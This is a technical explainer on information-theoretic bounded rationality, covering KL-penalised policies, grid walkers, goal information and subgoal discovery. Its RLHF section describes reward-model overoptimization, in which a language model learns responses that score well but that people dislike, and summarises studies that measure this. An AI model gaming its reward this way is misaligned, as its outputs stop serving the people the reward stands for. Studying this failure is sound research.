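The first two terms give the drop in uncertainty about the action when the agent sees that it is in state s. The last term accounts for how much attention the agent will need in the places a turn now may lead to.

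In the test, an agent crosses a grid of 40 by 17 cells from west to east by jumping northeast, east or southeast. The penalty is 10 for landing in water and 1 for any other jump. There are four paths. One is entirely on land, two consist of lily pads, and the fourth is on land but ends in water. Half of all jumps from a lily pad land one row too far north or south, so the agent must watch its position closely to avoid the water. On land, jumps always land where intended, and several are equally good in each cell.

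Van Dijk and Polani first used the single-decision method from the colony study, which treats all states as equally likely. By this method, the best performance needed 0.86 bits per step, but the policy used 1.07 bits given the cells the agent actually visited. Part of the trade-off curve also fell as information increased, which cannot be right because an agent can always ignore extra information. Updating the state distribution along with the policy removed the dip and lowered the figure by 0.03 bits.

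Looking ahead lowered the agent's information use to 0.78 bits, about 25% less than the single-decision method, with no loss of performance. The single-decision agent was as likely to take the northern lily pads as the land path beside them, but the agent that looked ahead took the land path whenever it could, using more information in its first five steps to reach it.

The saving fell to about 10% when the agent was allowed to perform somewhat worse, and then disappeared. At the lowest values of β, looking ahead did slightly worse than the simpler method. Van Dijk and Polani call their method a heuristic, and neither version always finds the best trade-off. They also don't count the effort of estimating future costs, which they suggest may outweigh the benefit when performance need not be close to the best.

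### Agents that remember

All of these walkers can see exactly where they are. When an agent has to rely on memory, a count of the bits in its actions doesn't include the bits it stores. Marzen (2025), in *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states, and resource-rational maximiners*, charges for both. The agent maximizes

value − b I(M;A) − c I(H;M)

where H is the history of everything it has seen and done, M is its internal state, and b and c are prices. I(H;M) is how much of its history the agent retains, and I(M;A) is how much of that affects its actions. The trade-off curve becomes a surface that gives the highest value for every combination of the two amounts.

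Histories grow without limit, but Marzen proves that the agent can treat two histories as one if they imply the same probabilities for the state of the world. The general algorithm still quickly becomes too demanding, and Marzen's worked example is a simple one in which the agent tracks a drifting number through slight noise.

Marzen also gives a reason to be careful about treating actions as codes. The length of a code for the actions depends on their entropy, which is usually larger than the mutual information and may be much larger. Recording the coin-tossing walker's route takes 1 bit per turn, although the walker uses no information about the maze.

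### Distances measured in steps and bits

*A space of goals* goes from single routes to the map as a whole. On an ordinary map, the distance between two places is the length of the shortest route between them. Archer and colleagues add the cost of the information it takes to follow the route:

distance from s to g = expected steps + (1/β) × information used

They count only the agent's part, including the first decision. The distance nearly equals the number of steps at large β, while information dominates at small β.

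Symmetry is one property that disappears. On a 5-by-5 grid with moves in four directions, the center and a corner are four steps apart. At large β, going from the center to the corner takes 1.42 bits, but coming back takes 5.42. A walker can reach a corner from anywhere with two kinds of move, and the walls keep it from overshooting. Reaching the center can require any of the four moves, depending on where the walker is, and the walker has to stop in the right cell.

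Corners also move closer together as information is given more weight, because they are easy to find. Archer and colleagues drew maps of an 11-by-11 grid on which the distances match these costs as nearly as possible, averaging the two directions between each pair of cells. The map is a flat square at large β, but at small β it looks like a sheet wrapped around a ball, with the corners close together even though they are the farthest apart in steps. This depends on the rule that walking into a wall only wastes a step. With a heavier penalty, walkers would avoid the walls and the corners would move outward.

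Counting the information a walker needs also changes straight lines. The closest equivalent to following a compass bearing is using the same mix of actions in every cell, which requires no information. In ordinary geometry, a walker on a shortest route also reaches every point along the way by a shortest route. When information counts, there may be no such points between the start and the target.

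The triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route, also fails. On a 7-by-7 grid with β = 0.01, the distance from a corner to the next cell along the edge is 73.9. Going through the cell diagonally next to the corner cuts it by 85%, to 10.92. With so little information, a walker following a single policy must act almost the same way everywhere. Most of its moves in the corner run into a wall, and it has only about a 1.6% chance per step of moving straight to the target. With a detour, it can use one policy to leave the corner and another to reach the target.

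Hikers do something similar in fog. They aim well to one side of their destination, walk until they meet a fence, and then follow the fence back. But a hiker has to remember which stage of the plan they are in, and the figure of 10.92 doesn't count that memory. Each leg of the walker's detour has its own average action, and switching between them adds nothing to the figure. Archer and colleagues conjecture that adding a suitable penalty for switching would restore a relaxed form of the triangle inequality, but they have not yet worked out what that penalty should be.

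## A language model fine-tuned under a penalty for change

Developers of language models use a penalty much like the walker's, but for a different purpose. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Training on a large body of text makes it fluent and knowledgeable, and developers then fine-tune it to give answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, uses their choices to learn to score any response. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score higher.

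The reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained hard enough against it can arrive at responses that score well but that people would dislike. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

maximize E[r(s,a)] − w E[D(π(a|s) ‖ π₀(a|s))]

The state s is the prompt, the action a is the whole response, and r is the reward model's score. The original model, π₀, is the default policy. The penalty weight w is the inverse of the trade-off parameter β, although papers on language models often write β for w.

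### The best policy under the penalty

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of what the best policy looks like. Define a new distribution by reweighting the original model:

p(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/w) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives, for each prompt,

E[r] − w D(π ‖ π₀) = w ln Z(s) − w D(π ‖ p)

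Z(s) does not depend on the policy, and the last divergence is zero when π equals p and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/w)

This solution is the same as the colony's, except that the original model replaces the average action. Because the original model is a fixed default, finding the solution doesn't require alternating between two updates.

The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as when a program checks solutions to mathematics problems. If the original model is right with probability c, the smallest divergence that raises this to m is

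m log₂(m/c) + (1 − m) log₂[(1 − m)/(1 − c)]

| Original success rate | Bits to reach 90% | Bits to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.51 | 6.64 |
| 10% | 2.54 | 3.32 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.15 |

The 0.53 bits in the third row matches the figure for the bird that picks the full feeder nine times in ten. The last column, log₂(1/c), is the divergence of a policy that keeps only the original model's correct answers, in their original proportions. The weight w needed to reach 90% accuracy depends on the original model's accuracy. It is 0.23 for a model that starts at 10% and twice that for one that starts at 50%.

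The proof allows the policy to be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some of them. Dymetman illustrates the effect of this limit with a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols, which count as correct if the first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol by looking only at the one before, so it can't enforce the match in general. At w = 0.1, the ideal policy would spread its answers over all nine correct sequences, but the trained model produces a single sequence 97% of the time. Dymetman argues that something similar may explain why language models trained on checkable answers often lose variety.

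### Choosing the best of sixteen responses

Best-of-n sampling improves responses without training the language model further. The original model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

To find how far this departs from the original model, give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the original model's responses that score lower. The original model's ranks are spread evenly. The highest of n ranks has probability density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence in nats is

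∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. Identifying which of the 16 responses won takes 4 bits, but the divergence is smaller because it concerns only the winning response, not the 15 that lost.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the original model rarely writes the same response twice. But suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and "yes" scores higher. Best-of-16 then gives "yes" in all but one of 65,536 cases, and its divergence is just under 1 bit, far below the 2.65 bits the formula gives.

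When ties are rare, best-of-16 achieves nearly the highest win rate possible for its divergence from the original model. Its response outscores a fresh one from that model 16 times in 17, or 94.12% of the time. The best policy with the same divergence would win 94.13% of the time.

### Measured curves of reward against divergence

If the scores of the original model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy shifts the whole curve upward. A divergence of K nats raises the average score by σ√(2K), so the first bit of divergence raises it by 1.18 standard deviations and the second by only 0.49. However, this is the score that training optimizes, and people may not prefer the higher-scoring responses.

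Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the difference. Asking people would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played their part. Its choices between pairs of responses trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues then optimized language models against these. With d for the square root of the divergence, the large model's score followed

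best-of-n: d(a − b d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 8.5 bits, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000, or about 14.4 bits.

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so Gao and colleagues advise against using divergence to compare different methods. They found that the penalty did not improve the large model's score at any given divergence. It had an effect similar to stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

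Newer studies have extended these curves to other methods. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty weight on a summarization task and a dialogue task, and two reinforcement learning algorithms produced almost the same curve. Methods that skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to people's comparisons also give worse results at high divergence, according to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

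How much divergence is worth allowing depends on how much the reward model has learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for rewards that follow a bell curve. If people have made M comparisons and a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

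M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest, so a policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those 2M. Divergence beyond ln(1 + 2pM) can't raise this limit, which grows very slowly with the amount of data. If every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only 37%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices. They then applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true reward for each amount of data. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve, a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and statistical tests could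 separate it from the predicted curve only for the larger reward models. The trend also held with noisy labels, where about a third of the choices were reversed. The theorem explains why true reward levels off but does not predict the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

### The same formula in control, inference and deliberation

The penalized objective is older than its use in language models. Dymetman traces it to control problems that Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov studied in 2005 and 2007. In Todorov's problem, a system drifts at random when left alone, and the controller pays for the KL divergence between the controlled motion and the drift. This cost turns the Bellman equation into a linear one. With z(s) = exp(βV(s)) and p₀ for the drift,

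z(s) = exp(βR(s)) Σ p₀(s′|s) z(s′)

Linear equations are much easier to solve, and a linear equation of the same kind made it possible to solve the two-junction maze by hand.

An agent usually can't choose the next state directly, only an action. In that case, as Larsson and colleagues describe, the value of a state is a soft maximum over actions:

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ π₀(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the expected reward of the next step plus the value of the state it leads to. Suppose the default policy gives equal probability to two actions worth 1 and 0. The soft maximum is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 10. It approaches the average of 0.5 as β falls to zero, and the true maximum of 1 as β grows. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q from experience, uses the true maximum. Soft Q-learning uses the soft maximum instead, usually with a uniform default policy.

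Control as inference, the subject of a 2018 review by Sergey Levine, derives the objective from probability theory. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) set out the argument in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*. Suppose an agent follows its default policy, and any course of events counts as a success with probability proportional to exp(β × total reward). The problem is then to infer how the agent probably acted, given that it succeeded. For a language model, Bayes' rule gives π₀(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/w) up to a constant, which is the optimum derived above. With a pass-or-fail reward, as the penalty weight approaches zero, this becomes the original model conditioned on being right.

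When actions can go wrong, the exact answer to this question would assume some good luck, since successful journeys tend to be lucky. Because an agent can't control its luck, the method keeps the world's transition probabilities fixed and looks for the policy closest to the exact answer. Finding that policy again means maximizing reward minus a KL penalty.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, interpret the divergence as the cost of deliberation. Their agent can't examine every option, so it draws options at random from a prior and accepts each one with probability

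exp(α(U − U*))

where U is the option's utility, U* is the highest utility possible, and α plays the role of β. The first option it accepts follows the same reweighted distribution as before. Take a language model that is right 10% of the time and needs to be right 90% of the time. It can accept every correct answer and one in 81 of the wrong ones, which takes nine draws on average. A higher α gives better choices but requires a longer search, with diminishing returns. The length of the search depends on how common good options are, not on how many options there are in total.

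Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what the quantities in this theory mean. The divergence can represent a change to a network, or the effort of steering a system or searching. Whether it also measures the information used depends on the default policy.

### When the penalty limits information used

The identity behind the colony's algorithm holds for any default policy ρ(a) that ignores the state:

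Σ p(s) D(π(a|s) ‖ ρ(a)) = I(S;A) + D(π̄ ‖ ρ)

If we multiply and divide π(a|s)/ρ(a) by the agent's average policy π̄(a), take the logarithm, and average over states and actions, the penalty becomes the information used plus the KL divergence of π̄ from the default policy ρ. This divergence is never negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on the information used, and the two are equal when ρ is the agent's average policy.

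The walker whose correct turns are left, right and left has a penalty of 1 bit per turn if the default policy turns each way half the time. Information about where the walker is accounts for 0.92 bits of this, and its overall preference for left accounts for the other 0.08 bits.

The bound does not apply to the penalty in RLHF, because the original language model also receives the prompt as input. Suppose a model gives a different correct answer to each of 1,024 equally likely questions. Its answers carry 10 bits of information about the questions. If it already gave the same answers before fine-tuning, the penalty is zero.

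With such a default policy, the penalty instead limits how much information the response carries about something that was unavailable to the original model. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the original model receives the prompt but has no information about which responses people prefer. By the same identity, the average divergence is at least the information that the responses carry about the preference data, given the prompt. Similarly, a default policy that receives the state but not the goal makes it possible to measure how much an agent uses its goal.

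### Learning the default policy

The identity suggests a way to penalize information used directly, which is to adjust the default policy during training so that it matches the agent's average behavior. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, built a learning program that does this. After each step in state s, the program moves its default policy slightly toward its current policy in that state:

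new ρ(a) = (1 − η) ρ(a) + η π(a|s)

where η is a small learning rate. If the policy stops changing, ρ settles on its average. The program computes the soft maximum with this ρ and chooses actions according to ρ(a) exp(βQ(s,a)). When it explores at random, it also draws actions from ρ, so it tries generally useful actions more often. This is an online version of the Blahut-Arimoto method used for the colony.

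In a 3-by-20-cell corridor with the goal at the right end, the program learned to go right sooner than both Q-learning and soft Q-learning with a uniform default policy. It did about as well as the other two in an 8-by-8 grid that required one rare but essential move. Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested it on 19 Atari video games, with scores scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The new program's best scores averaged 413%, compared with 389% for soft Q-learning and 356% for a standard deep Q-learning program. It had the highest score in 11 games.

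The program raises β as the errors in its value estimates shrink, so the penalty matters mainly early in training and has little effect on the final policy. The benefit is in how the program learns, so these scores don't show how little information the games require. Learning the default policy is risky when an action is useful only once and usually harmful, because the action's default probability may fall so low that the program never finds out when to use it.

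Leibfried and Grau-Moya extended the approach to simulated robots, whose joints can move by any amount. The average policy depends on what the agent does in every state, so the Bellman equation can no longer be used to improve the policy in each state separately. As in the colony study, Leibfried and Grau-Moya assume a fixed distribution of states and have no proof that the whole procedure converges.

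### What the penalty counts besides information

With a uniform default policy, the penalty in each state is log₂ of the number of actions minus the entropy of the agent's policy. Penalizing this divergence is therefore the same as rewarding entropy, or random behavior. An agent that always takes the same one of four actions incurs a penalty of 2 bits per step, although it could do so without observing anything. A language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens can incur a penalty of up to 15.6 bits per token when it writes a predictable word.

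The choice of default policy also affects how well training works. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared an entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from the original model, using language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Training with the penalty stayed stable at a learning rate of 0.000001. With the entropy bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model quickly overoptimized at any rate above a tenth of that. An entropy bonus doesn't keep a model close to the fluent text it learned to write.

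When the default policy is the original trained model, the penalty excludes what the model already knew and covers only what fine-tuning changed. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested how much of their earlier ability they lost. Divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and 96% in a small network that classified digits as odd or even. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on example answers. It also kept models closer to the original, even without an explicit penalty.

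Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence in the opposite direction, D(π₀ ‖ π), which is large when the new model stops giving responses that the old one often gave. The values in the two directions can differ greatly. For best-of-16, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds of 2.65 bits in the usual direction and 17.6 bits in the other.

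In either direction, the divergence includes changes unrelated to the goal. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can move away from the original model without gaining any reward, while a small but well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially. Suppose a model begins one response in a thousand with "Certainly", and fine-tuning makes it begin every response that way. This adds about 10 bits of divergence per response, even though the opening carries no information about the prompt. By comparison, raising the model's accuracy from 10% to 100% can add as little as 3.3 bits.

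## A walker in six rooms whose target changes

The walker in the maze always had the same target, so its policy could have the target built in. A walker with a new target on every journey also has to use information about where it is going. In the 2010 paper that set out the parsimony hypothesis, Van Dijk and colleagues also calculated how much of this information the walker needs.

### The goal as a second source of information

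They add a variable G, the current goal, to the perception-action loop, with an arrow from it to every action. The goal stays the same until the walker reaches it or gives it up. The policy becomes π(a|s,g), and because each goal brings its own rewards, the utility of an action becomes U(s,g,a). The information the walker uses about its goal is

I(G;A|S) = Σ p(s,g) D(π(a|s,g) ‖ π̄(a|s))

where π̄(a|s) is how often the walker takes action a in state s, averaged over its goals. This average is the default policy, and it depends on where the walker is but not on where it is going. Relevant goal information is the smallest I(G;A|S) of any policy that reaches a stated level of value.

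The calculation has to include the state because a goal alone rarely determines what to do. Someone heading for the fifth floor needs to know which floor they are on to tell whether to go up or down.

The method is the same as for the colony, except that the walker has a separate set of habits for each state:

π(a|s,g) = π̄(a|s) exp(βU(s,g,a)) / Z(s,g)

Suppose a walker starts in a random cell of a five-cell corridor, and its target is equally likely to be any of the other four cells. In the middle cell, half the possible targets lie on each side, so the first step requires 1 bit of goal information. In the cells next to the middle, three of the four possible targets lie on the same side, so the step requires 0.81 bits. At either end, the walker can go only one way, so it needs no goal information. The first step requires 0.52 bits on average, while identifying the target would require 2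 bits.

### How much goal information six rooms require

In the 2010 study, the walker moves north, east, south or west through a grid of six rooms joined by doorways, and a move into a wall has no effect. Every cell in the rooms is equally likely to be the target. The walker earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the target, and each step of delay multiplies this reward by a discount factor of 0.9.

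The walker achieves close to 90% of the highest value with about half the goal information that the best policy uses. Given the discount, it would achieve about the same value if it always arrived one step late, or if it never reached the target on one journey in ten.

Van Dijk's *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (2013) repeats the analysis on a grid with about 675 possible targets and a penalty of 1 for each step. Naming one of these targets takes 9.4 bits, but the best policy uses only 1.06 bits of goal information per step. With four possible moves, no policy could use more than 2 bits per step. Van Dijk compares this to a person's working memory. The agent has to store the whole goal somewhere, but it needs only a small part of it at any moment.

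The amount of information the walker needs varies from cell to cell. It is high near the center of the grid, where the target could be in any direction. Toward the edges, most targets lie in the same general direction, so the walker can usually go that way without checking where the target is. It needs less information beside a wall because fewer moves are useful there. In a doorway only two moves are useful, so the walker can't need more than 1 bit, and it often needs less than in the neighboring cells.

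The walker's need for information about its goal also peaks locally in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away from them, where the lines leading to different doorways cross. These cells are decision states, in which the walker must consult its goal to choose well. Walkers tend to go from one decision state to the next.

This pattern arises because the walker postpones decisions under this policy. If going north suits every target and going east suits only some, a walker that minimizes goal information goes north whatever its target is. Van Dijk found that such walkers keep to lanes in line with the doorways, whereas walkers that choose evenly among the best moves spread out more. If the target changes on the way, the walker's earlier steps are more likely to suit the new one too. An onlooker also learns less from those steps about where the walker is going.

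Deciding late can be dangerous, for example when a driver turns at the last moment at high speed. Van Dijk and colleagues assume that the rewards already account for such risks, so the best policies avoid them.

### Exchanging goal bits for sensory bits

A policy that uses little goal information may need more information about the walker's position. To weigh the two costs against each other, van Dijk and colleagues minimize

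(1 − α) I(G;A|S) + α I(S;A|G) − β E[U(S,G,A)]

where α, between 0 and 1, is the relative price of sensory information. The solution is

π(a|s,g) ∝ π̄(a|s)^(1−α) π̄(a|g)^α exp(βU(s,g,a))

The walker now starts from a blend of two habits: what it usually does in this cell and what it usually does when it has this target. If using goal information carries a heavy penalty, the first habit dominates, and the walker relies on its position as much as possible to choose its moves.

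In a simpler six-room grid, van Dijk found that the two kinds of information could replace each other only when performance was below the maximum. A walker that had to perform perfectly needed a certain amount of each, no matter how heavily each kind was penalized.

That is not a general rule. Suppose a traveler is going to a museum or a stadium, in rain or sunshine, and all four combinations are equally likely. Only the train works for the museum in the rain, and only the bus works for the stadium in the sun. Otherwise either is fine. The traveler can take the train whenever it rains and the bus whenever it is sunny, which uses 1 bit about the weather and none about the destination. Taking the train to the museum and the bus to the stadium works equally well, but uses 1 bit about the destination and none about the weather. When several actions tie for best, the choice among them can change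 which source all the information comes from, without making the results worse.

### From new information to subgoals

The figure of 1.06 bits per step counts the same information repeatedly. Over a journey of 30 steps it would add up to about 32 bits, more than three times what it takes to name the target. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the goal information at each step is new:

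I(G;Aₜ|past,sₜ) = H(G|past,sₜ) − H(G|past,sₜ,Aₜ)

Here "past" means the walker's earlier actions. The formula gives how much the walker's next move reduces the uncertainty about the goal for someone who has watched it so far. If the past also includes the states, the new information over a whole journey can't average more than the 9.4 bits that identify the target.

A walker that starts in the middle of the five-cell corridor uses 1 bit on its first step. A walker starting in the next cell would need 0.81 bits there, but the first walker has already chosen a direction when it reaches that cell and needs no new information.

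The places where new information comes in can then serve as subgoals. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the policy that uses the least goal information at the chosen level of value.
2. Simulate journeys with different starts and targets. At the start of each, give every target the same probability, and after each move, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule according to how likely the policy was to make that move for each target.
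3. For each cell, average how much uncertainty about the target the next move removes.
4. Take the cells where this average peaks as transition points.

A visitor enters a hall with two doors, each leading to a room with four cupboards, and is equally likely to need any of the eight cupboards. Walking down the hall takes no goal information, choosing a door takes 1 bit, and choosing a cupboard takes 2 more. Once inside the right room, the visitor can forget which door it was. Getting through the door is a natural subgoal because the information the visitor needs changes there, from which door to which cupboard.

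On the six-room grid, van Dijk and colleagues averaged over sequences of up to five steps and found the largest transitions at doorways and corners. Two of the cells they compare need almost the same total information, but much more of it is new in the cell in front of a doorway.

Van Dijk later added a measure of old information, which is what the walker's past choices reveal about the goal beyond what its next move does. Old and new information are both high around doorways, because the walker stops needing to know which door to take and starts needing to know where in the room the target is. Only new information peaks at crossing points in the open floor, because the walker needs more detail about its target but still needs the information it was already using.

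### Comparison with bottlenecks on a map

Researchers in reinforcement learning look for subgoals because subgoals can speed up learning and let an agent reuse skills in new tasks. They usually look for bottlenecks, which are states such as doorways that connect otherwise separate parts of the environment. Some programs count how often successful journeys pass through each state, and others represent the environment as a network and find places where only a few links connect large regions.

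*Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011) proposes goal information as an alternative. Its method assumes a set of tasks that share one map but have different goals. It finds the states where new goal information comes in and automatically builds a hierarchical policy from them. The policy consists of options, which are stretches of behavior, such as "walk to the east door", with their own starting states, rules of action and stopping conditions. The walker consults its goal to pick an option, then follows that option until its stopping condition is met.

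Van Dijk and Polani's method differs from the bottleneck methods, although both single out doorways and *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) lists them together. A door halfway along a corridor that leads to every target is a bottleneck, but a walker passing through it needs no new information about its goal. A crossing point in the middle of a room does require new information, but the walker could easily go around it, so it is not a bottleneck.

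Van Dijk and colleagues argue that their definition is more fundamental because bottleneck methods depend on a designer's assumptions about what makes a good subgoal, while theirs assumes only that organisms economize on information. But their definition also needs a list of goals and their probabilities, and the transition points would move if every target were in one room. The procedure also starts from a good policy for every goal, which is a drawback if subgoals are meant to help an agent learn such policies. A program that counts visits can begin after a few successful journeys.

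### Grouping goals that call for similar actions

An agent that can use only a few bits of information has to treat some goals alike. Suppose a courier has a parcel for one of four equally likely lockers, two in each of two rooms. Choosing the right locker earns a reward of 10, the other locker in the same room earns 8 because the recipient will probably find the parcel, and the wrong room earns nothing. Always choosing the right locker takes 2 bits.

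At β = 0.5, the courier goes to the right room 99% of the time but chooses the right locker only 72% of the time. It uses 1.08 bits and earns 9.4 on average. Nearly all of the information goes into choosing the room, and the courier has begun to act as if there were two destinations instead of four. It groups the destinations by room without being told about rooms, because choosing the wrong locker in the right room loses little reward.

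Van Dijk tested whether something similar happens on a map by replacing the exact goal G with a label L that has only a few possible values. The problem is to choose the labels so that they keep as much as possible of the information that affects action:

minimize I(G;L) − β I(L;A|S)

This is an instance of the information bottleneck method, a general technique for compressing one variable while preserving what it reveals about another. Its solution gives two goals the same label when they call for similar actions in most states:

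p(l|g) ∝ p(l) exp(−β Σ p(s) D(π(a|s,g) ‖ π(a|s,l)))

With six labels in a six-room grid, the groups nearly matched the rooms. To find the best number of labels for a map, van Dijk divided the information the labels carry by the maximum they could carry, log₂ of the number of labels. In grids of four, six and nine rooms, this ratio was highest with one label per room. In a six-room grid with rooms of unequal size, it was highest with seven labels, two of which shared the largest room.

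The match with the number of rooms is weaker evidence than it looks. Each target ended up in exactly one group, and all targets were equally likely, so the ratio measures only how equal the groups are in size. Giving each of six equal rooms its own label yields a ratio of 1, and merging two of the rooms lowers it only to 0.97. The group boundaries are better evidence, because they tend to run through the doorways even though the method receives information about the rooms only through the walker's policy.

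Van Dijk also looked for labels that keep I(S;A|L) high, so that once the label is known, the walker's position is as informative as possible about its next move. This produced different groups, which crossed walls into neighboring rooms and divided the map into broad regions, such as the northeast. Like a compass bearing, these labels help the walker relate its position to its target but leave out the walls. The best way to simplify a map therefore depends on what the labels must preserve, even for one agent with one set of goals.

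### What an extra layer costs

Hierarchies can also divide up the work of a single decision. Van Dijk studied this with a walker that has one fixed target and needs at least 1.39 bits about its position per step. In the layered version, the walker first chooses an option, O, and then an action, looking at its position both times. The total information used is

I(S;O) + I(S;A|O) = I(S;A) + I(S;O|A)

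The last term can't be negative, so adding a second layer never lowers the total. It raises the total whenever the option carries information about the state that the action does not.

With two options, the load was equal at 0.82 bits per layer. One option stood for east and the other for west, and the second layer used its information to distinguish north from south. Each layer therefore handled 41% less information than a single decision-maker would, but together they used 1.64 bits, 18% more.

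Memory can make up for the increase. A single-layer walker that remembers its previous action needs only 1.14 bits of further information about its position. If it remembers everything, it needs only 0.064 bits, because moves in this grid never fail and it can work out where it is from where it started. When van Dijk gave the layered walker four options and a memory of the last one it chose, at some settings each part used less than 1.39 bits and the average total was also slightly lower. Van Dijk calls this a free lunch but concedes that the reduction in the total may not be significant. The calculation also leaves out the memory and the information needed to pass the chosen option from one layer to the next.

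### States defined by goals

All of these models start with a fixed set of states and determine which of them an agent can treat alike. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) instead let the goal define the states. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group things under one concept when they serve the same purpose. For example, to a thirsty person, anything they can drink from is a cup.

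In this theory, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. A telic state (from the Greek *telos*, "end") is a set of distributions that the agent ranks equally. Someone who only wants to reach the park can put all the routes there into one telic state. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass the café and those that don't.

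This goes further than grouping cells with the same best action, since it applies to whole sequences of events. But the agent must have a set of possible observations and actions before its goal can divide them up, and Amir and colleagues also assume it has a fixed model of its environment.

An earlier paper, *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024), connects these states to limits on information. It considers an agent that can change its policy by at most δ bits of KL divergence at a time and can't notice differences in its chance of success smaller than ε. A set of telic states is controllable if the agent can reach every state in it from its default policy in a finite number of such changes. If a state is out of reach, the paper's algorithm finds the policy in that state closest to the default, moves as far toward it as δ allows, and creates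 an intermediate state there. The agent can then aim for this intermediate state, which is better than its present result but short of its target.

Amir and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a walker that takes 30 random steps along a line. The walker wants to finish between 1 and 3 and to avoid finishing between −3 and −1. By default its steps average zero with a standard deviation of 1, ε is 0.1, and δ is 1 bit per step. They report that moving the target region half a unit to the right puts it out of reach, so the algorithm adds an intermediate state. By their own formulas, however, the walker could meet the new goal without an intermediate state by halving the spread of its steps and drifting slightly to the right, using only 0.46 bits per step.

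The intermediate state is a different kind of subgoal from a doorway. It is a stage in changing the policy and doesn't require the walker to pass through any particular place.

### Parsimony and planning as explanations of hierarchy

Van Dijk uses these results to argue that parsimony could explain why hierarchies exist. The usual explanation in machine learning is that they speed up later learning, because an agent that already knows how to get to a door doesn't have to relearn the way there for every target beyond it. Van Dijk objects that an agent can't tell in advance which subgoals will help with tasks it hasn't met, but pressure to save information acts on whatever the agent is doing now.

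Whether this argument favors layers depends on how processing information uses resources. If resource use is proportional to the total number of bits, the layered walker without memory is worse off than the single decision-maker, and parsimony favors no hierarchy. Layers help if the limit is on the busiest part, or if resource use rises faster than the amount of information. In flies' eyes, for example, energy use rises roughly with the square of the information rate. If decision-making followed the same law, two layers at 0.82 bits each would use about 30% less energy than one at 1.39. But nobody has shown that it does, and the comparison leaves out the energy needed for communication between the layers.

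Parsimony also leaves out the effort of working out what to do. Van Dijk's calculations start with a known map and find the best actions by going through every state and goal, but they count only the information the walker uses when it acts. Accounts based on planning start from the effort of finding those actions. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* looks for options that reduce this effort, and notes that other researchers have chosen options for their variety, their performance on given tasks, or how efficiently an agent can represent them.

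A grid of 675 cells has about 455,000 pairs of start and target. If the cells form six equal rooms, only about 75,000 of these pairs lie within a single room, and a planner that solves those can handle the rest by adding routes between doors. Planning this way would help even an agent with unlimited capacity to consult its goal.

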